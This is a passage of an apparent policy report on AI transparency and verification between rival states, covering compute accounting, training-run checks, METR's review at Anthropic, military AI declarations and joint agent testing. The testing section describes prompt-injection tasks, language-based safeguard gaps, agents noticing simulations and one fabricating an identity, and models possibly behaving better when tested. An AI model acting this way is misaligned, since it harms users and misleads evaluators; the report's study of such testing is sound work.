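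The most acceptable option was a promise to write a national AI strategy, which requires little of a government and reveals little about its systems to rivals. Agreement on principles for particular uses of AI, which could require a state to give something up, had the highest expected impact but was less acceptable. Delegates also preferred paying to train other countries' legal reviewers, who check whether new weapons comply with the law of war, to publishing an outline of how their own reviews work. These results fit the theory that the easiest measures to agree on are weak evidence of intentions, although delegates found the military talks both acceptable and useful.

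The survey can't support much more than that. Puscas reports averages but not how many delegates answered. If there were 20, one delegate changing a score from 2 to 4 would move the average by 0.1, so the difference between 3.3 and 3.4 isn't meaningful. The gap between 3.7 and 2.5 is too large to explain this way. But UNIDIR chose whom to invite, and the meeting's rules kept the countries' names secret, so readers can't tell whether the states with the most advanced AI took part. Puscas calls the results illustrative, and a high score doesn't commit any state to the measure.

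In discussion, delegates disagreed in ways that the scores do not show. Some worried that states could not build confidence around AI without defining it. Others replied that states had agreed on measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. Supporters of a global process feared that small groups would develop local standards that nobody could later merge, while others pointed to the success of regional measures in cyber security. Several wanted help for countries that do not develop AI, so that those countries could take part on more equal terms.

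UNIDIR's experts cited the governance of outer space as a warning, because governments spent so long on the details that companies wrote their own practices to protect their investments. Much the same has happened in AI, where many developers published safety frameworks before governments agreed on how to judge them.

None of the sixteen options includes a way for one state to check what another declares. Leaving this out probably made the list easier to discuss, but rival states would still have to decide how much of any declaration to believe.

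### What a rival would need to know

Suppose a government declares that a company on its territory trained a model on 10,000 chips and that the model failed a test of weapons knowledge. A suspicious neighbour would need to establish four things: that the company trained the model as described, that the model really failed the test, that nobody secretly trained another model at the declared data centre, and that there is no secret data centre.

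This breakdown comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews and adapts a framework from nuclear inspection. The paper points out that a cheat will choose to evade the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false training records but only 20 per cent of secret data centres, a rational cheat will build a secret data centre, so the whole system is only about 20 per cent effective.

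Many transparency measures involve a narrower claim. A state that says "we tested this model before release" only has to prove what it did to one model, so nobody needs to search for secret data centres. Proving that it is not building a certain kind of model requires all four checks. Narrower claims are a sensible place to start, though they leave a rival unsure what else exists.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller projects would escape verification, and they will be able to do more as chips and training methods improve. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification to give governments time to understand and prepare for the newest AI abilities before these spread, but not to prevent their spread permanently.

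### Counting computing power

Inspectors could check how many chips a country has by following a random sample of them from the factory to the scrapyard. Chips already in use would be harder to check, because their history might be missing. Checking what the chips do is harder still. One approach is to account for their time as an auditor accounts for money.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which provides 900,000 chip-days of work, and says that all of it went into one model. Inspectors repeat small parts of the training and calculate that the whole run needed only 600,000 chip-days. If power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, the company has to explain the other 300,000. It may have worked inefficiently, or it may have trained a second model.

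The method needs no access to the chips' contents, but it is imprecise. If its error is 10 per cent, the operator of a centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough for what Baker and colleagues would call a large project. Better precision might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

Devices that read a sample of the data passing between chips would reveal more. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips, and the host would fear that a device able to read this traffic could also be used to steal it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine a simple, open design, take apart randomly chosen devices and physically limit what the devices can send out. All of these precautions would be difficult for the United States and China.

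### Checking a training run

A developer can save copies of a model during training. To check the developer's account of how it trained the model, inspectors need access to these copies, the training data and the code, but they must not be able to take any of them away.

One arrangement is a small cluster of computers that the inspecting state supplies and guards against tampering, while the host controls the room and everything that leaves it. For each copy of the model saved during training, the developer first hands over a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors then pick a few stretches of the training at random, rerun each one on the cluster from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

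Inspectors do not have to repeat the whole training run. If the developer falsified one stretch in ten, 20 random checks have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch, and 30 checks have about a 96 per cent chance. This assumes that inspectors recognise a false stretch when they test it, which is difficult. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Researchers have also found ways to fake training records that pass a simple check, and Baker and colleagues list better tests as an unsolved problem.

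### Checking a test result

Evaluating an AI model can expose two secrets, the developer's model and the tester's questions. Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, is meant to protect both. The two sides first agree on a program and read its code. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, and the tester supplies the encrypted questions. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data. It releases only the result, such as "pass" or "fail", with a signature to show that the agreed program produced it.

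The UK AI Security Institute has tested confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, but none of these partners had much reason to attack the system. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a hostile state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024, and designers cannot always repair a flaw after a chip has left the factory. Replacing four million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

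Cryptography offers a way to rely less on the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that others can check without seeing the secret data behind it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

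A rival that had tested a model under agreed conditions and later bought access to the public service could demand proof that the same model was answering. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that such proofs multiply the computing needed by 70 to 95. That is far too much for everyday use but perhaps acceptable for a test. A test of 10,000 questions would take about as much computing as 700,000 to 950,000 questions without proof. The proof would show which model had answered, but not whether its developer had trained it to hide an ability.

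### Insiders

Checking compliance through people may be easier than checking it through machines, because governments already know how to run whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies. OpenAI named 287 people who contributed to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is then 95 per cent with 300 insiders and 18 per cent with 20.

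A state determined to cheat would therefore choose a small, loyal group and watch its members closely. Because such people influence one another, the simple calculation exaggerates the chance that someone will report the violation. Automation makes a small group more practical. Baker and colleagues note that fewer people may know about a violation as AI takes over more of the engineering. They expect data centres to keep some human staff, but a technician who replaces cables may not know what the computers are training.

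They conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, based on the chips' own security features, data taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. In 2025 they judged that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress. FlashProve makes some progress on identifying which model produced an answer, but it does not help find a secret data centre.

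### Safety work that rivals could share

Rivals would probably trust a checking method more if they had developed it together, as the American and Soviet governments did when they measured each other's nuclear tests. Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical AI safety research two rivals could do together without harming themselves. They considered four risks: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

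Verification research is well suited to cooperation between states because a method for proving how much computing power a training run used would not help improve the next model. The main danger is that a partner might hide a flaw in the method and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors who visit a data centre could also learn about its security, a problem that joint laboratory research would mostly avoid.

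They also favour work on shared protocols, such as standard procedures for reporting incidents or protecting a model from theft. The parties mostly write down what they all already know. The risk is more political, because governments and companies may try to make their own practices the international standard and put competitors at a disadvantage.

Sharing evaluations carries security risks. Testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and those techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step" as an example, which raised scores on many tasks and later became part of how some models work. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress towards it. Tests of whether a model can attack computer networks may reveal what the testers know about weaknesses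 in their own networks. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share.

A partner could misuse shared infrastructure, for instance by training its own models on computers meant for safety research. Sharing software for running tests is less risky, because countries can use the same software while keeping their most sensitive test questions private. Britain and Singapore have released such software, and a network of national AI safety institutes used it in a joint trial.

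All the researchers behind this assessment worked at Western institutions, so Chinese officials might rank the risks differently. A state that believes it is behind may worry less about helping its rival catch up and more about what inspectors would learn. But American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety, though their governments have cooperated much less. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans.

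UNIDIR's delegates rated publishing lessons from testing 3.5 for acceptability, while Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas. Both can be right, because a government that publishes lessons chooses what to leave out. Joint testing makes it harder to withhold the methods and results another state would most like to see.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The question of how much an outsider may reveal arose in practice in 2026, when Anthropic gave unusual access to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on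 test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The range was wide even though METR had extensive access, partly because the result depended on how it analysed the test scores.

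METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which readers of an incomplete biological weapons declaration usually do not.

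The trade-off is harder here than it was for nuclear tests. The superpowers could tell each other the yields of five old explosions without explaining how to build a better bomb. At Anthropic, evidence of why research had sped up could also show a competitor how to speed up its own. The company could release the estimated rate more safely than the explanation, but a rival government would need the explanation to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which protect its commercial lead as well.

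An earlier episode shows what an outside reader can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement gave less sense of how close the figure was to two, though it was not necessarily false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

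A company that knows an evaluator will compare its public and private accounts has a reason to keep them consistent. This reassures readers who trust the evaluator. A Chinese official has less reason to trust an American organisation that depended on an American company for its data, and would probably want a Chinese specialist to read the private version too. Anthropic could hardly agree to that, since it said it was withholding the information to keep it from other developers.

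The published findings might also fail to calm a rival. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. A foreign government that reached the same conclusion might speed up its own programme. It would be responding to an honest estimate, but most of the evidence that could confirm or correct its fears would have been removed.

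Confidential computing would solve only part of this problem. A secure chip could calculate a growth rate from private test scores and release only that number. But METR also had to interpret interviews and internal records. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them. Two governments cannot write a program in advance to interpret such evidence, so each would still need people it trusts to see it.

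## Declarations and summits on military AI

Since 2023, dozens of governments have promised in political declarations to be more open about their military AI. Most of these promises concern policies, legal procedures and good practice, and very few concern particular weapons. No government is known to have let foreign evaluators study its military AI as closely as METR studied Anthropic's research.

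### The Political Declaration

IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported that Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, presented an American draft declaration in The Hague in February 2023 and invited all states to join. The final text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, had 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 and 58 by May 2025. Most of these states are American allies or partners, and neither China nor Russia has joined.

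The declaration is not legally binding. It lists ten measures, A to J, that states "should" take. Seven of them would produce information that might reassure a rival.

| Paragraph | What states should do | What a rival would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles | Which forces have done so |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews | Which systems failed a review |
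| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | How many systems the officials rejected |
| F | Make methods, data sources and documentation open to audit | What the auditors found |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | What those uses are |
| I | Test systems throughout their lives | The results, and the test conditions |
| J | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off | Whether this works in combat |

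Only paragraph F of the declaration mentions transparency, and it means transparency to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". In a commentary on the declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that nobody outside that state's defence establishment gains a right to audit anything. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the declaration.

A separate list covers what endorsing states "will" do. They will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". The declaration sets no form, deadline or recipient for this information, and each government decides what is appropriate. According to Steene and Jenks, military AI here includes payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, so a government could arguably keep its promise by publishing a policy on recruitment. The biological weapons forms are more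 demanding because they contain specific questions, which the declaration lacks. A state that leaves Form F blank has visibly declined to describe its past programmes.

The endorsing states also promised to keep talking. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that 161 people from 60 countries attended the first plenary in March 2024, when 54 states had endorsed the declaration. The states set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led one on assurance, which covers testing and safeguards; Canada and Portugal led one on accountability; and Austria led one on oversight. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), the agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice, including an online toolkit for officials who manage AI projects.

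Meetings like these can make armed forces more competent. A small defence ministry that has never tested an AI system can copy a procedure that took the Pentagon years to develop, and fewer accidents would benefit its neighbours too. But the specialists who attended came mostly from friendly countries, so the exchange did little to reassure anyone who feared those countries.

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but it has turned against related efforts at the UN. In December 2025 the United States voted against two General Assembly resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI more broadly. It had supported a resolution on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, give the change of administration as one likely reason for the shift.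 The declaration has no exit procedure, so a government that loses interest can stop taking part without notice. The Open Skies Treaty, by contrast, required the United States to give six months' notice before it left.

### Three summits

Jenkins spoke at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted. Companies, researchers and civil society groups attend these summits alongside governments. Each summit has produced a non-binding text.

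| Text | States | United States | China | Russia | What states should share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | No | Lessons on reducing risk, and good practices |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 64 | Yes | No | No | Good practices and lessons learned |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No | Policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal review and risk assessment |

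The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025). In 2023 the signatories agreed to exchange good practices to better understand each other's national frameworks. China signed, making the 2023 text the only one that included both leading AI powers. The hosts had not invited Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

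The text from the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) encouraged "trust and confidence building measures" without specifying any. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

The third summit, in Spain in February 2026, went into more detail. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* lists four kinds of voluntary confidence-building measure: sharing information on policies and review methods, holding seminars and table-top exercises, exploring visits to facilities or centres of excellence, and considering arrangements for communication in a crisis. States would share information and allow visits only if consistent with national security. Visits would reveal the most, but the host could choose a less sensitive site, such as a training academy instead of a weapons laboratory.

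Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to a Reuters story on bbc.bm (2026). The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said in Dawn's version of the story that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

Secrecy can hardly be the whole explanation, because the text would not have required anyone to reveal secrets. Some governments may have seen it as a step towards rules that would limit them later. The US administration had already become more hostile to such efforts, and relations between Washington and its European allies were strained. Since a refusal could have any of these causes, it is poor evidence of aggressive plans. Still, the United States had signed the two earlier texts, so its absence attracted more notice than if it had never taken part.

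Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the pressure on the signatories in comments to Reuters, carried in Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. He said Russia and China were "moving very fast", which he thought made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. Under the security dilemma, a rival that heard only about the development would see another reason to hurry.

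### The talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike the declaration and the summits, the UN talks on autonomous weapons include the United States, China and Russia. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

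The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December 2025, comes closest to a transparency measure in its passage on legal reviews. Parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must examine whether a new weapon would break international law before they adopt it. The draft encourages states to exchange "relevant practices" in such reviews voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets.

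Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks radar stations without a human choosing each one. Its lawyers would ask how often the drone mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, what terrain it was tested in and how an operator can call it back. The army could share these questions with little risk, and another army's lawyers might learn from them. But a worried neighbour would want the answers, which would also show how to fool the drone or hide a radar from it. If a government shares only the questions, other states can see that it knows what to ask, but not whether it has ever rejected a weapon because of the answers.

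The same draft calls for procedures to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war, but these procedures are internal. A state would not have to tell a neighbour that an autonomous weapon had malfunctioned near their border, even though such a warning is one of the few disclosures that could prevent a false alarm.

States would also need to know which weapons an exchange covered. The experts' final report, agreed on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated, as a launcher is with its missile. In a modern network, one sensor may find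 a target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari points out that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Two states could therefore report honestly on similar networks and reach very different totals.

More than 70 states considered the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), campaigners complained that the report left out some of the progress but agreed that negotiations could start from it.

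The convention's members met in November to decide. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations, but *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked them. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Activists complained that the United States had also resisted stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view.

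The decision gives governments two more years to add something more useful than an exchange of review practices. This is difficult because the consensus rule lets any state block a disclosure requirement, including the states with the most to disclose.

### Confidence-building or binding law

Hardly anyone in these talks opposes confidence-building measures, but participants disagree about whether the measures should accompany, precede or replace a treaty. Puscas observes that states' statements on the measures match their general positions on regulating autonomous weapons.

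The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, insists that confidence-building measures must not substitute for binding law. Pakistan goes further and argues that the measures complement legal rules and get their meaning from them. If a state reports that its drones may fire without human approval, its neighbours need a rule to judge whether it has done anything wrong. The movement also has a tactical reason for its position, since a government that opposes a treaty could cite seminars and exchanges as proof that it is already addressing the problem.

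But some measures work without a rule against the weapon. The 1972 naval agreement made encounters safer without limiting either fleet, and a warning about a stray missile is useful whether or not the missile is legal. A treaty also does not guarantee honest declarations, as the Soviet returns on biological weapons showed. Pakistan's argument therefore applies better to declarations about compliance than to warnings and incident reports.

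The United Kingdom argued in 2023 that a binding instrument "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement" for reducing risk and building confidence. It added that confidence-building measures do not rule out a treaty and would still be necessary to make one work. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports the last point. Its members began exchanging information yearly 12 years after it entered into force, because they had found that the legal ban did not remove their doubts.

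Türkiye wants to proceed step by step, starting with confidence-building measures that would make later progress easier. Past experience offers only limited support for this approach. European states did move from announcing military exercises to limiting tanks, but political change in the East may explain both steps. Members of the biological weapons convention have exchanged confidence-building forms for almost forty years without agreeing on inspections. A government that wants to start with confidence-building measures could make its position more credible by saying what it would negotiate next, and when.

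Russia's working paper of July 2022 refers to the role of confidence-building measures in regional and global collective security. Five months earlier, Russia had not answered Ukraine's request under the Vienna Document to explain the Russian troop build-up. A government's support for confidence-building in a conference paper therefore does not reliably show what it will do in a crisis.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pressed for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. In a June 2025 report on other military uses of AI, he also encouraged states to develop transparency and confidence-building measures at the regional level. Bruun and colleagues count submissions from only 31 member states for that report, compared with 73 for his 2024 report on autonomous weapons. They take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. Some governments may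 therefore be silent because they have no policy to share yet, rather than out of secrecy.

### Lessons from the European Union

Sofia Romansky is an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and coordinates the expert commission that the REAIM process set up. In a 2025 paper, she separates confidence-building measures based on capabilities, such as data exchanges and verification agreements, from those based on behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. She considers behavioural measures more practical for AI because software is hard to inspect, and argues that exchanging information can be useful even without verification. She also looks to the EU's AI Act for a way forward, although the act excludes systems made only for military purposes.

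The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans the worst, such as using AI to manipulate people into harm. High-risk uses, such as safety components in vehicles, must pass a formal assessment. Limited-risk uses, including chatbots, mainly require disclosure that AI is involved, and the rest fall under voluntary codes. Developers therefore know early which rules they must meet. Romansky suggests that governments likewise begin with the possible harms of military AI, and she finds that no global initiative does so yet. Governments already agree more about the danger of AI in nuclear command than about most other uses, as a 2024 US–China statement on human control showed.

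A list of the five or ten most dangerous military uses of AI could help governments decide what to disclose. Each state could report on every use listed, and its neighbours could see which ones it had left out. A promise to share "appropriate" information about all military AI is too vague to test.

Romansky also proposes an oversight body, perhaps with help from UNIDIR. She expects it to begin by offering expertise and advice. It might later arrange outside audits and testing frameworks, but she doubts that it could punish anyone. If rival states could agree on an auditor to trust, it could see secret records and publish only a conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic. This would reduce the trade-off between transparency and security.

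Romansky goes too far when she treats the negotiation of the act as a confidence-building measure in itself. EU members already share a parliament and a court, and few of them fear attack by another member. The act also lets officials demand a company's documents and penalise it if it refuses, whereas no common authority has such powers over rival armies. Romansky herself notes that EU members still invoke an exemption in the EU's founding treaties to keep defence matters out of common rules. If close allies do this, a voluntary scheme that includes Russia or China is likely to achieve much less cooperation.

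### What a published policy tells a rival

No state is publicly known to have revealed a military AI secret because of the declaration, a REAIM text or the UN talks. No known disclosure is comparable to the five nuclear test yields that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other in 1988. Governments may have shared more in closed working groups, but mostly with friendly states. Much of what the United States offered as a model was already public. Its rules on autonomous weapons date from 2012, and the Pentagon adopted its AI ethics principles in 2020.

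A published policy can still be informative. Under the American directive on autonomous weapons, as Steene and Jenks describe it, senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. A Chinese analyst can learn from this that the United States permits these weapons and considers them risky enough to need special approval, and can see which officials give it. The analyst does not learn how many weapons the officials have approved or whether they have ever refused one.

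The policy is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because an aggressive government also wants weapons that obey orders and would write many of the same rules. Publishing the rules constrains a government slightly, but the next administration can openly rewrite them.

More detail would help, but some of it would be dangerous to share. Under the declaration, states should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A neighbour would be glad to know that a drone heading for its border can be recalled. But an enemy that knew how the recall signal worked could send it or jam it. If the drone returned home whenever it lost contact with its operator, jamming alone would turn it back.

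A defence ministry could report each year how many autonomous weapons it reviewed, how many it rejected or sent back for changes, and how often it waived the review. These figures would not show an enemy how a weapon works. A rival could not check them directly, but a parliamentary committee with access to the files could, and other states could ask the ministry about a sudden rise in waivers.

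## Joint testing of AI models and public reporting

Governments have been more open about testing civilian AI models than about testing weapons. Since 2024, specialists from nine countries and the European Union have worked together on testing models, and dozens of companies have answered the same questions about how they manage risk. China belongs to neither arrangement. These arrangements can show whether transparency methods work in practice, but they are poor evidence of how a rival would react.

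### The network of institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Their specialists test frontier models and look for better ways to test them. A year later, ten such institutes and offices formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its mission statement, the network set out to achieve "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". In practice, members have worked on how to test models and left each government to decide what to allow.

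In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the network's work more accurately than the old one. It probably also makes membership easier for governments that disagree about regulation, because they can still agree that tests should be good.

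### Three exercises

American, British and Singaporean specialists ran the first joint exercise in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that anyone can download, on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts when summarising or explaining a text. Since each team could run its own copy, any difference between their scores had to come from the testing or from chance. *International joint testing exercise*, a later account by the British institute (UK AISI), gives the main lesson of the early exercises: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

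The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. A model that refuses to help with a crime when asked in English may agree when asked in Telugu, because developers do most safety training in English. The testers gave translated requests in ten languages to two open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

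The same nine members carried out the third exercise in July 2025, this time on agents, which are AI models that can use software tools to complete a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was merely risky, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

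The agent worked with simulated tools, so it could not cause real harm. Two other AI models read the record of everything it had done and judged whether it had behaved safely. People who knew the language judged the same record, and their verdicts were final. The table gives the results.

| Model and measure | Average | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A as agent: tasks passed | 46% | 33% | 57% |
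| Model B as agent: tasks passed | 23% | 14% | 35% |
| Model C as judge: disagreement with people | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Model D as judge: disagreement with people | 28% | 23% | 41% |

These pass rates were much lower than in the second exercise, where some reached about 99 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. Failing a task also did not always mean that an agent had done something dangerous. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and could fail if it used a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A foreign government would want to know how many of the failures were due to incompetence and how many were dangerous, which the pass rate does not show.

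### Where the testers disagreed

The institutes mostly divided the work instead of all repeating the same test, so the exercise was not a contest between laboratories. Annotators disagreed about what counts as safe, for example whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some also forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others readily marked a case as impossible to assess. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English labels, and members discussed unclear cases, but Seah and colleagues conclude that more of these questions should have been settled before testing began.

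The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators. Overall, the judges disagreed with the annotators in roughly a quarter of cases, even though nobody had a reason to cheat. If two rival governments had run this test, each might have suspected the other of choosing a judge that favoured its own models.

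Individual institutes also tried their own changes. France rewrote the judge's instructions, which had told the judge to decide whether a task was malicious even though the testers already knew. South Korea tested models of different sizes and found that larger versions were usually safer. But one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version, and the Korean testers could not establish whether the model was less safe or the judge had graded it wrongly.

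In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open-weight models, E and F, two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle. The testers then changed one setting at a time, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, or the limit on how much text the model could read and write. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate far more than any of these settings. Doubling the text limit made almost no difference.

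The network has published its methods and its overall scores but not the names of the models in the third exercise. Withholding the names spares developers embarrassment and makes it easier for them to cooperate, but it also stops outsiders from checking the results, including one on which two published accounts disagree. According to Seah and colleagues, higher temperatures made Model E less successful and had no effect on Model F. In the shorter account from UK AISI, Model F became less successful and Model E was unaffected. This is probably a slip in one of the two texts, but a reader who does not know which models were tested cannot rerun the test to find out.

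The work continued on a smaller scale in 2026. In June, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They chose the subject because the third exercise had shown that agents often struggle with it.

### How far a result can vouch for a model

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular tools and settings, on a particular set of tasks, and it can still vary by chance. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 easier puzzles, solving each in some attempts but not in others. If it solves such a puzzle half the time, two institutes that each try once will get different results half the time, even if neither makes a mistake. Seah and colleagues found that most of the benefit of repeating a test came from the first five attempts, but they ran the fraud and leakage tests only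 once for each model and language.

The number of tasks also limits what a good result can prove. Each agent faced 156 tasks per language. An agent that fails 1.9 per cent of the time has a one in 20 chance of passing them all, yet in 100,000 tasks it would fail about 1,900 times. This estimate assumes that the agent's real work resembles the test, which is hard to ensure for a model that people use for such a wide range of tasks.

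A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a high one. An agent that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but when an agent fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or faulty equipment. Models E and F ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the puzzles they failed. The UK institute thinks that more capable models would have worked around these faults. A later model, or the same model used more skilfully, might succeed where the tested one failed.

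Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which happened in English at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent invented a person and applied for a US social security number in that person's name, while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. A model might also behave better in a test than outside it, which would be much more dangerous for a government relying on the result because the model would seem safer than it is.

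Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. Model A did better than Model B in every language, and a flaw in the tasks would have affected both. A government could therefore say with some confidence that one model is safer than another in a particular respect, but it could not conclude from tests like these that either model is safe.

### Allies and outsiders

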